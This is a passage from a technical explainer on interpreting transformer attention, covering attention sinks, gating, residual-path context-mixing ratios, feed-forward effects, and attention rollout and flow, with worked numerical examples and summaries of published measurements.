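If the sink has a weight of 0.95, the output has length 0.05, and the longest value has length 1, then the sink's value has length at most about 0.105.

The same head can switch between collecting information and doing nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. A head in Llama 2-7B attends in varied patterns over computer code but puts its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text. The paper proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which a head must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. ReLU attention, which replaces softmax with a function that turns negative scores into zeros, does not need a sink because it can give every token a weight of 0.

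A token's key makes it a sink, even if its content is irrelevant. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, showed this in four vision-language models. In one layer of each model, they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the key of the main text sink. These tokens then drew 91% to 97% of the attention that went to the image, whereas random keys of the same length drew at most 9%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned offset in the queries, the way the first feed-forward sublayer transforms the position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of the three weakened, moved or removed the sink.

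### What a sink does to the other weights

If a sink has a weight of 0.95, all the other tokens in the head share the remaining 0.05. A token with a weight of 0.03 then has 60% of the remainder, even though it looks negligible on a plot. Dividing a token's weight by $1-s$, where $s$ is the sink's weight, gives its share of the remainder. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the first token's average weight is 0.708, this multiplies a typical weight by about 3.4. A small absolute weight is therefore weak evidence that a token is unimportant within a head, unless the reader has accounted for the sink.

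Rescaling the weights to exclude the sink can also exaggerate a token's importance. In a head that puts 0.999 on the sink, a token with a weight of 0.0008 has 80% of the remainder, but it adds almost nothing to the layer's output because the head's whole output is small. Comparing the length of the head's output with that of the other heads in the layer shows whether the rescaled weight is misleading in this way.

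In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a head's output is a better test of whether the head is active than its weight on the first token. They switched off heads in 14 language models, choosing the heads separately for each input, and measured accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. Of the 12 criteria they tried for choosing heads, output length relative to the head's layer was the best in 8 models and among the best three in 13. Looking only for a high weight on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also produce a short output by attending to several tokens with short values.

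Sinks can change which input looks most important even when they hardly affect the answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues asked models about small objects in photographs and marked where each object was. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an average of about four image tokens away from the object took 66% of the attention that the question paid to the image. The experimenters then edited the keys of these sinks so that they no longer attracted attention, and left their values alone:

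| Model | Top image token lies on the object, before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the freed attention went to the text sink, and the weight on the object stayed about the same. The object moved up the ranking because the tokens above it lost their weight. A reader of the original plot would have concluded that the models were attending to other tokens instead of the object.

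### Whether sinks only switch heads off

On the passive account, a sink absorbs attention weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere, and its short value vector keeps the head's output small. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers have confirmed the predicted short value vectors in BERT, vision Transformers, Llama and OLMo, although how training shortens them is still unclear. When Fesser and colleagues set the value vectors of such sinks to zero in pretrained vision Transformers, the final representations of the image changed little. Giving the sinks value vectors of ordinary length, or removing the attention to them, did much more damage.

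Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink's value also cancels part of what the other tokens contribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other but about −0.2 with the first token's value. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same opposition in all five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models they studied, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2.

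A little algebra shows what this opposition can do. As in the removal formula, let $p$ be the sink's weight, $v$ its projected value and $r$ the rescaled average of the other values. The squared length of the head's output is then

$$\|y\|^2 = p^2\|v\|^2 + 2p(1-p)\,v\cdot r + (1-p)^2\|r\|^2$$

Suppose that ordinary values have a length of 1 and the sink's value $v$ a length of 0.2, with the cosines just given, and that the remaining weight is spread evenly over many other tokens. The average of those tokens' values, $r$, then has a length of about 0.45, and $v \cdot r$ is −0.04. If the sink takes all the weight, the output has a length of 0.20. At a sink weight of 0.75 the length is only 0.14, because the other tokens' remaining contribution partly cancels the sink's. The head's output is therefore shortest when the sink has most of the weight but not all. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured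 curves of this shape in Llama.

However, the dip in the curve is weak evidence that the sink value opposes the others, because the curve would dip even if they were at right angles. In that case, the same formula gives a minimum length of 0.18 at a sink weight of 0.83. The negative cosines are better evidence of opposition, and they make the dip deeper.

The main experiment for the active account shrank the first token's value in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B without changing the attention weights in the layer. The model predicted text less well as the value approached zero, with perplexity rising steadily, which rules out the simplest passive account, in which the value is too short to matter. The result does not establish that cancellation is the reason, since later layers may instead rely on the nearly constant vector that the sink adds. Replacing the value with one of equal length at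 right angles to the others would distinguish the two explanations.

The length of the first token's value vector still accounts for most of the gap between the token's weight and its contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, accounting for direction lowers the first token's length-corrected share only slightly, from 0.159 to 0.142. In the 1B model, it raises the share from 0.147 to 0.243. Both averages are positive, so the first token's value vector on average points along the layer's output, even though it opposes the value vectors of other tokens.

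Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe the sink in a way that fits either account. More weight on the sink scales down all the other contributions in the head by the same factor. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that sinks also push some heads towards nearby words, and that design changes can suppress sinks without making a language model worse. Models trained with sinks depend on them, but a model trained differently can evidently do the same work without them.

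### Sinks that carry content

Tokens that attract attention from all positions, called sinks, can have values that are short or of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-Giant, a vision Transformer. In the early and middle layers, sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting those values to zero substantially changed the model's final representations. Replacing them with the corresponding values from a different image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks added was not specific to the image.

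Zhang, Martin and colleagues found a similar exception in Gemma 4. In the layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, the question was too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens acted as sinks instead, receiving 63% to 81% of the attention to the image in two of the models. These tokens had values of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers. When they shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted into the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers returned to the text. Anyone who discards sinks before rescaling the other weights should therefore first check that the sinks' values are small.

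### Models built without sinks

If sinks form because a head has no other way to output nothing, a model with an off switch should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1, to 15-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On the head's output, one multiplier per entry | 4.8% |
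| On the head's output, one multiplier per head | 7.3% |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current position, and it could close almost fully. The passive account predicts this. A gate on the values depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can't turn off a head at one position and leave it active at another. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't turn off a head at all.

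Without a sink, the weights on ordinary tokens are larger and easier to compare, but they no longer describe the whole mixing step. With a gate $g_i$ at position $i$, the head's output becomes

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(g_i \odot v_j)\,W^O$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the most effective version, the gates averaged 0.116, so they blocked most of what the attention weights had collected. A token can have a weight of 0.9 in a head whose gate is closed and contribute nothing. Gates that act on separate entries can even reverse the order of two tokens. Suppose that the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gate is (0.1, 0.9). Before the output matrix, the gated contributions are (0.07, 0) and (0, 0.27), so the token with the lower weight contributes almost four times as much.

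OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, like DeepSeek-V4, instead have a learned term in the softmax denominator. This term absorbs the weight that would otherwise go to a sink, so when the visible weights sum to nearly 0, the head's output is also close to 0.

Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, provide a rough test of whether weights become a better guide when sinks are weak. In Llama 3 models, 86% to 90% of heads gave the first token a weight above 0.3, compared with almost none in GPT-OSS-20B and the gated Qwen3.5 models. Park and colleagues let each model keep only 2,048 of 8,192 tokens and scored it on long-text tasks as a percentage of its normal result. They selected the tokens either by attention weight or by how far a token's value lay from the average value, and always kept the first token and the 128 most recent ones:

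| Model | Selected by attention weight (SnapKV) | Selected by value (ValueDiff) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 91.3% |

Attention weights did worse than values in all four models, and the gap was widest in the two gated ones. The model had to discard tokens before it had read the rest of the text, and a token that gets little attention at first may get more later, so the result is poor evidence about what a weight means at the position where the model computes it. But it does show that low-weight tokens are not safe to ignore even when sinks are weak.

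Gates do not remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision Transformer with gates, sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks that broadcast a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) found that gating did not have its published effect in models with about a million parameters. They also describe Kimi K3, a large language model with gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers carry information forward in a running memory of fixed size and compute no softmax weights, so an attention plot of this model leaves out about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

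## What the residual connection carries past attention

Every contribution described so far passes through an attention weight. A position's own vector can also reach the next layer through the residual connection, which applies no weight. With $u_i$ for the summed output of the heads at position $i$ and $m_i$ for the output of the feed-forward sublayer, one layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + u_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + m_i$$

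Suppose that every head at position $i$ gives position $i$ itself a weight of 0. Then $u_i$ contains no value from $x_i$, but $x_i$ is still in the sum at full size. In a model that normalises only the inputs of its sublayers, the same step repeats through all $L$ layers:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(u_i^{l} + m_i^{l}\big)$$

The first term, $x_i^0$, is the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Later terms may cancel part of it, but no attention weight scales it down. How this affects an input depends on the input's position in the sequence.

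### At the position of the prediction

A text generator predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. It compares this vector with an output vector $w_t$ for each candidate token $t$. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the simplest case, a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward sublayers. The score of a candidate is then

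$$\text{score}_t = x^{0}\cdot w_t + \sum_h \text{out}_h\cdot w_t$$

where $\text{out}_h$ is the output of head $h$. The first term contains no attention weight. If the last token is "Barack", the model can use this term to raise the score of "Obama" while all its heads attend to other words. An attention plot would show almost nothing on "Barack", yet replacing that word would change the prediction. In a deeper model, the feed-forward sublayers can also work directly on the vector for "Barack".

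For each prediction, the residual connection carries only the token at the predicting position past attention. In a chatbot, the last token before the answer is often a formatting marker, so the user's words must reach that position through attention. BERT has a similar constraint when it fills in a hidden word, because the predicting position holds only a mask marker.

### At other positions

Attention is the only operation in a standard Transformer that moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. A token at any position other than the one where the prediction is made can therefore affect the prediction only through attention. If its attention weight is exactly 0 at every other position, in every head and layer, it cannot affect those positions.

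The residual connection carries a token's vector forward through the layers, so later layers can still use it. A token can have attention weights near 0 in the first 29 layers and a weight of 0.6 in layer 30, where a head reads a vector that still holds the token's content. A low weight in one layer, or even in all the early layers, therefore does not show that the token is irrelevant.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined how deep into the network a model still depends on the vectors at earlier positions. They replaced one token's vector in one layer with an average vector and measured the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and replacing them after that had little effect. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025),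 in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same decline at about the same relative depth in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In these models, a low weight in the second half of the network is consistent with the model no longer needing the token at its original position. The token may still have mattered, because earlier layers could already have copied its content elsewhere. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, early layers hardly built on what the model had computed at earlier positions. Csordás and colleagues found that the transfer of this information started at around layer 40, and that a single layer moved most of it. In such a model, low weights in the first few dozen layers are very weak evidence of which tokens the answer will depend on.

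### The context-mixing ratio

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the position itself. They extended their norm-based analysis from the heads to the whole attention block, which in BERT consists of the heads, the residual connection and the subsequent layer normalisation.

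Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned offset. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the standard deviation is one number that divides every term, so the operation can be split among the terms without approximation. Write $y$ for the sum that enters the normalisation, $m(z)$ for the mean of the entries of $z$, $s(y)$ for the standard deviation of the entries of $y$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned multipliers and offsets. Then

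$$g(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma$$

$$\tilde{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i} g\Big(\sum_h a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big)}_{C_i\ \text{(context)}} + \underbrace{g\Big(\sum_h a_{ii}^h f^h(x_i)\Big) + g(x_i)}_{P_i\ \text{(the position itself)}} + \beta$$

The position's own part, $P_i$, has two terms: what the position contributes through attention to itself, and what the residual connection carries. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

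$$r_i = \frac{\|C_i\|}{\|C_i\| + \|P_i\|}$$

If the context part has length 1 and the position's own part has length 4, the ratio is 20%. Kobayashi and colleagues computed it for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same kind, on Wikipedia passages. They compared the full version with four versions that leave something out:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean |
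|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 45.0–100% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the heads' contributions | 85.2% | 4.9–100% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with an assumed half for the residual path | 48.6% | 22.5–50.0% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual path | 22.3% | 2.0–65.7% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual path and normalisation | 18.8% | 1.3–61.3% | 16.2% |

The average position in BERT-base therefore gives itself only 2.9% of the attention weight, but its own vector accounts for 81.2% of the combined length. A plot of the weights usually understates the influence of the token at the position itself more than that of any other token. It overstates the influence of the other tokens, because even a large attention weight controls only a modest part of the block's output. The figures near 48% come from assuming, as the attention rollout method also does, that attention and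 the residual path matter equally, which is not true in these models.

Kobayashi and colleagues found three reasons the context part is so short. First, the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector (to an estimated 0.88 times its length in BERT-base). Second, much of the attention weight goes to tokens with short projected values, such as separators. Third, the multipliers in the normalisation further reduce the heads' output relative to the residual vector. The first reason does not hold for small models. In BERT-tiny, the matrices lengthen vectors by a factor of 1.86, and the mixing ratio is 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

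The ratio also depends on how much the prediction at a position relies on context. It is generally higher in early layers than in late ones, but for mask markers it rises to 19–30% in the middle and late layers of BERT-base, compared with 15–20% overall. A mask marker has no content worth preserving, so BERT must use the context to predict the hidden word. When a visible word fits its context, training rewards BERT for reproducing it, and the residual connection already supplies it.

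Earlier researchers had found that they could replace the learned weights of many heads with uniform ones and lose almost no accuracy. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio may explain this. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the size of the residual vector. The ratio also measures contribution with $s(y)$ fixed, whereas removing a token would change $s(y)$ and therefore the scale of every other term.

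### What the feed-forward sublayer does to the mixture

The feed-forward sublayer receives one vector per position, but that vector already contains information from several tokens. Suppose the vector is (10, 0.5) and the second entry came from another token through attention. A feed-forward unit computes 20 × (second entry − 0.3) and adds the result to the second entry only if it is positive. Here it adds 4, so the second entry grows from 0.5 to 4.5, nine times its original size. If attention had brought in 0.3 or less, the unit would have added nothing.

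Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, looked for such effects in BERT, RoBERTa and two small text generators, GPT-2 and OPT. They used integrated gradients because a feed-forward sublayer is not linear, so its output does not split neatly among tokens. This method raises the input from zero in small steps and adds up each token's share of the change, so that the shares sum exactly to the output. They then compared the ranking of token contributions before and after each component, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones.

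Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the ranking by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It often amplified the link between word pieces that form one word, or between words that form a name or a set phrase. This amplification correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how often two word pieces occur together.

The rest of the layer undid most of the feed-forward network's change to the ranking. In most layers the vector on the residual path was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, so adding the two largely restored the earlier ranking. The next normalisation also shrank the few entries in which the feed-forward output was extreme. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries to which the normalisation applied the smallest multipliers, the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. The cancellation was weaker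 in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the feed-forward network had changed the ranking most. A ratio computed for the attention block alone is least reliable in those layers.

In larger text generators, the two sublayers have related opposing effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors occupies, in one part of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention raised it by 5.4% on average, and the feed-forward sublayer lowered it by 6.6%. Effective rank describes the vectors as a group, so it does not show which token's contribution grew or shrank.

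### Measurements in text generators

BERT normalises the sum after each addition, which resets its length. Most current text generators normalise only what enters a sublayer, so the running vector tends to grow with depth, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes. If attention outputs stay the same length, each one then makes up a smaller share of the total in deeper layers.

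Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, compared the two lengths in LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers. The last column below converts their ratio $r$ into a share, $r/(1+r)$, for a rough comparison with BERT:

| Layer | Length of attention output ÷ length of incoming vector | Attention's share of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.4 | 58% |
| 2–4 | 0.4–0.5 | 29–33% |
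| 5–16 | about 0.3 | 23% |
| After 22 | below 0.15 | below 13% |
| 40 | about 0.08 | 7% |

The attention output includes what each position takes from itself, so these shares are not strictly context-mixing ratios. Still, the figure for layers 5 to 16 is close to the 22.3% that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT-base before normalisation. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where the relative length of attention's output dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention sinks partly explain the short outputs. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that heads attending mainly to the first token add much less, relative to the incoming vector, than other heads.

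Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, reported a much larger ratio for Mistral-7B, where the incoming vector is typically about 100 times as long as the attention output. In LLaMA-13B, it is about 3 times as long in layers 5 to 16 and 12 times as long in the last layer. The two studies used different models and summarised the ratios differently, so neither study's figures can be assumed to hold for text generators in general.

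The first position can also distort averages over positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the vector at the first position in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B is about 14 times as long as typical vectors at later positions. With vectors of those lengths, the first position in a 256-token text would supply about 43% of the sum of squared lengths. A ratio based on that sum would make attention look weaker at ordinary positions than it is.

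Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested whether attention's share predicts influence. They studied ten text generators with 3 to 176 billion parameters and computed the share in each layer as

$$\lambda = \frac{\|x+u\| + \|u\| - \|x\|}{2\,\|x+u\|}$$

Here $x$ and $u$ are the incoming vectors and attention outputs of all positions together. The formula averages the length of $u$ with the amount by which adding $u$ lengthens $x$, then divides by the length of $x + u$. If $x$ has length 10 and $u$ has length 1, attention's share is 9.1% when they point the same way, 5.2% when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The zero is a weakness of the formula, because an opposing output still changes the vector.

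They combined these shares with estimates of how attention moves information between positions, and so predicted how much influence each input position has on the next token. For comparison, they measured how sensitive the probability of the predicted token was to small changes in each input embedding. They scored the distance between the two profiles from 0, for identical profiles, to 1, for profiles with all their influence at opposite ends of the text:

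| Treatment of the residual path | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.62 |
| Equal halves | 0.60 |
| Measured share | 0.09 |

Without the residual path, the calculation assigned nearly all the influence to the first token. In the measured profiles, recent tokens also had substantial influence, and the calculation reproduced this when it used the measured shares. When Herasimchyk and colleagues used a simpler share, $\|u\|/(\|x\|+\|u\|)$, the distance was 0.24, so the direction of the attention output matters as well as its length. The comparison was almost the same when they set input embeddings to zero instead of measuring sensitivity to small changes.

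They also changed the balance between attention and the residual connection by multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Weaker attention should shift influence from the earliest tokens to the most recent ones, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 average changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that the residual path affects which positions matter. But the profiles are averages over about 1,000 texts, and a token's influence in a particular text can be very different from the average for its position.

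Silva and colleagues reached a compatible result for individual instructions. They found that treating attention and the residual connection as equal contributors overstated an instruction's importance, and that the error grew as the text got longer. A score that weighted the two paths by the lengths of their vectors rose and fell with the probability that the model would follow the instruction.

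Some new designs replace the plain sum. *DepthBench* (2026) compares models that enlarge the residual vector, keep four parallel running vectors, or let each sublayer choose among the outputs of earlier ones. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, a layer's input is a softmax-weighted average of the token's embedding and the summed outputs of earlier blocks of layers. A low weight in this average can reduce how much the token's embedding contributes, and an ordinary attention plot does not show that weight.

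### A small addition can decide the prediction

It is tempting to conclude from these ratios that attention hardly matters in late layers. That would repeat the original mistake with lengths in place of weights. Take a running vector of (10, −0.1) and two possible answers. The score of "yes" is the second entry and the score of "no" is its negative, so the output layer uses only the second direction:

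| | Vector | Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | (10, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| Attention adds (0, 0.3) | (10, 0.2) | 0.2 | −0.2 | yes |
| Attention adds (5, 0) instead | (15, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | no |

The addition that changes the answer is only 3% as long as the vector it is added to, while the addition that leaves the answer unchanged is half as long as the vector. A token with an attention weight of 0.05 and a projected value of (0, 6) could produce the smaller addition. A final normalisation that divides both entries by the same number would change the margins but not the answer.

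In real models, the final normalisation makes direction matter even more. *READ* (2026), a study of a video model without attention, shows that when this step removes the running vector's length, an addition that only lengthens the vector leaves every score unchanged. The same algebra applies to a Transformer with that kind of normalisation. A ratio of lengths would count such an addition in full, even though it has no effect on the scores.

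Csordás and colleagues found that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B added relatively little to the running vector, and that skipping one of them barely changed what later layers computed. Yet skipping one changed the model's current predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This shows that a relatively small addition can matter a good deal, but it does not isolate the effect of attention, because they skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward sublayers.

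In pruning experiments by Saikumar and Varghese, however, many late attention outputs were both small in magnitude and dispensable. The researchers removed 8 to 16 of the 40 attention sublayers from 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, choosing those whose query and key matrices interacted least. Average accuracy on seven language tasks stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

One study measured accuracy, which changes only when a different answer takes first place. Csordás and colleagues instead recorded the largest shift in the output probabilities on mathematics problems, which other researchers had found to be unusually sensitive to removing layers. A short attention output is therefore better evidence that a model can usually do without a sublayer than that the sublayer made no difference to a particular answer. A more informative test for a single answer is to project the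 attention output onto the difference between the output vectors of the two leading candidates. In the table, that projection includes the addition of 0.3 but not the addition of 5.

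## How information reaches the output through other tokens

Attention plots label each position with the token at that position in the text. In the first layer the label is accurate, because each position's vector holds only its own token and its place in the sequence. After that, every vector also contains values from other positions, and later layers attend to these mixtures. A weight of 0.6 on the word "parties" in layer 20 therefore applies to whatever mixture that position holds by then. Information from one token can reach the output after being copied into another token's position, even if the predicting position never puts a noticeable weight on the first token.

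### A two-layer example

Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C, and a model with two layers of one head each, without feed-forward sublayers or normalisation. To keep the arithmetic short, each head passes vectors on unchanged, so a projected value equals the vector itself. A starts as (2, 0), while B and C both start as (0, 1). The model reads its answer from position C: "yes" if the first entry of the final vector is above 1, and "no" otherwise. The weights, rounded, are these:

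| Layer | Receiving position | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | C | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In layer 1, position B collects (1.8, 0.1), and the residual connection adds its old vector, which gives (1.8, 1.1). Position A becomes (4, 0) and position C becomes (0, 2). In layer 2, the head's output at position C is

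$$0.01\,(4, 0) + 0.95\,(1.8, 1.1) + 0.04\,(0, 2) = (1.75,\ 1.125)$$

Adding the residual vector gives a final vector of (1.75, 3.125), and the answer is "yes". A supplied all of the 1.75 in the first entry, 0.04 directly and 1.71 through B.

If A had been (−2, 0), with the same weights, the first entry would be −1.75 and the answer "no". Zeroing A's value in layer 2 alone lowers the entry only to 1.71, so a test confined to the last layer would find A dispensable. Changing B from (0, 1) to (0, 5) does not alter the first entry at all. The token with 95% of the last layer's weight has no say in the answer through its own content, and the token with 1% decides it. (In a real model, changing B would also change its query, and perhaps whether it copies A.)

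### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both treat the network as a graph in which attention weights connect each position to the positions in the layer below. For each layer $l$, they average the weights over the heads and put them in a matrix $W_l$, where row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives. The residual connection adds the identity matrix $I$, and halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

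$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

The matrix product scores an input token at a final position by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the results. In the example, A's score at position C is 0.005 × 1 for the direct path plus 0.475 × 0.45 for the path through B, or about 0.219.

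Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection, and paths that share a connection must share its capacity. An input token's score is the largest total flow between it and a final position. Token A's path through B can carry 0.45 and its direct path 0.005, so its score is 0.455. The calculation runs separately for each token, and the scores need not sum to 1.

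| Token | Weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.219 | 0.455 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.261 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

Both methods find the route that the last layer's weights don't show. They still rank A lowest because they estimate how much information from each token reaches the output layer, not whether that layer uses it.

The rollout formula also shows that a low weight is a fair guide to a token's relevance when every other position gives the token a low weight in every layer. If none of these average weights exceeds $\varepsilon$, each layer can add at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the token's largest rollout score at any other position, so after $L$ layers the score is at most $L\varepsilon/2$. With 32 layers and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.016. Checking only the weights from the predicting position is not enough. In the example, A fails the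 condition because B gives A a weight of 0.9.

### How well the two methods track influence

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small Transformer with six layers of eight heads, which they trained to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. The model reads its answer from a summary marker, so they took the marker's attention to each word as that word's score. They then replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two over 2,000 sentences:

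| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In layers 3 and 4, a word's attention weight barely predicted its influence, and the correlation between the two varied widely across sentences (a standard deviation of about 0.5). Tracing the weights back to the input restored a strong correlation. We would expect this if the upper layers attend to positions that have already collected information from the important words.

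In the first row, however, raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds its own token, did about as well as rollout over all six layers. In this model, a low first-layer weight was therefore a decent sign of low influence. Rollout in layer 1 differs from raw attention only in the entry for the marker itself, which the identity matrix raises, yet the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.32. Evidently, these figures depend heavily on how a single token is counted.

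The results on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema used a copy trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tested it on 100 sentences. They compared the scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The same comparison in the small six-layer model gave 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2, each DistilBERT average is uncertain by roughly 0.02, so the advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention is small, and all three correlations are poor. Rollout's success in the six-layer model is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a large language model.

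### What the two methods leave out

Rollout and flow use only attention weights averaged over the heads, so they leave out value vectors and feed-forward sublayers, and they count a sink as a major source. They also assume an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which does not match the measured splits. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions and suggest that flow does better than rollout because it is less strict about the proportions.

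Text generators cannot attend to later positions, which causes a further problem. Abnar and Zuidema's experiments used models without this restriction, and they warned that with it both methods would be biased towards the first tokens. For example, suppose there are three tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After 12 layers, rollout at the last position gives 94% to the first token, 5% to the second and 1% to the last, even though no head gave the first token more weight than the other tokens it could attend to. This happens because weight can only move towards the beginning and stays at the first position once it gets there.

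Some of this tilt towards early positions may be real. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how masked attention itself favours those positions as information spreads. But Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured substantial influence from recent tokens.

Attention sinks make rollout even less reliable. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six models, including BERT, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma2-2B. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences, so they can't show which words mattered in a particular sentence.

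### How far a position still identifies its token

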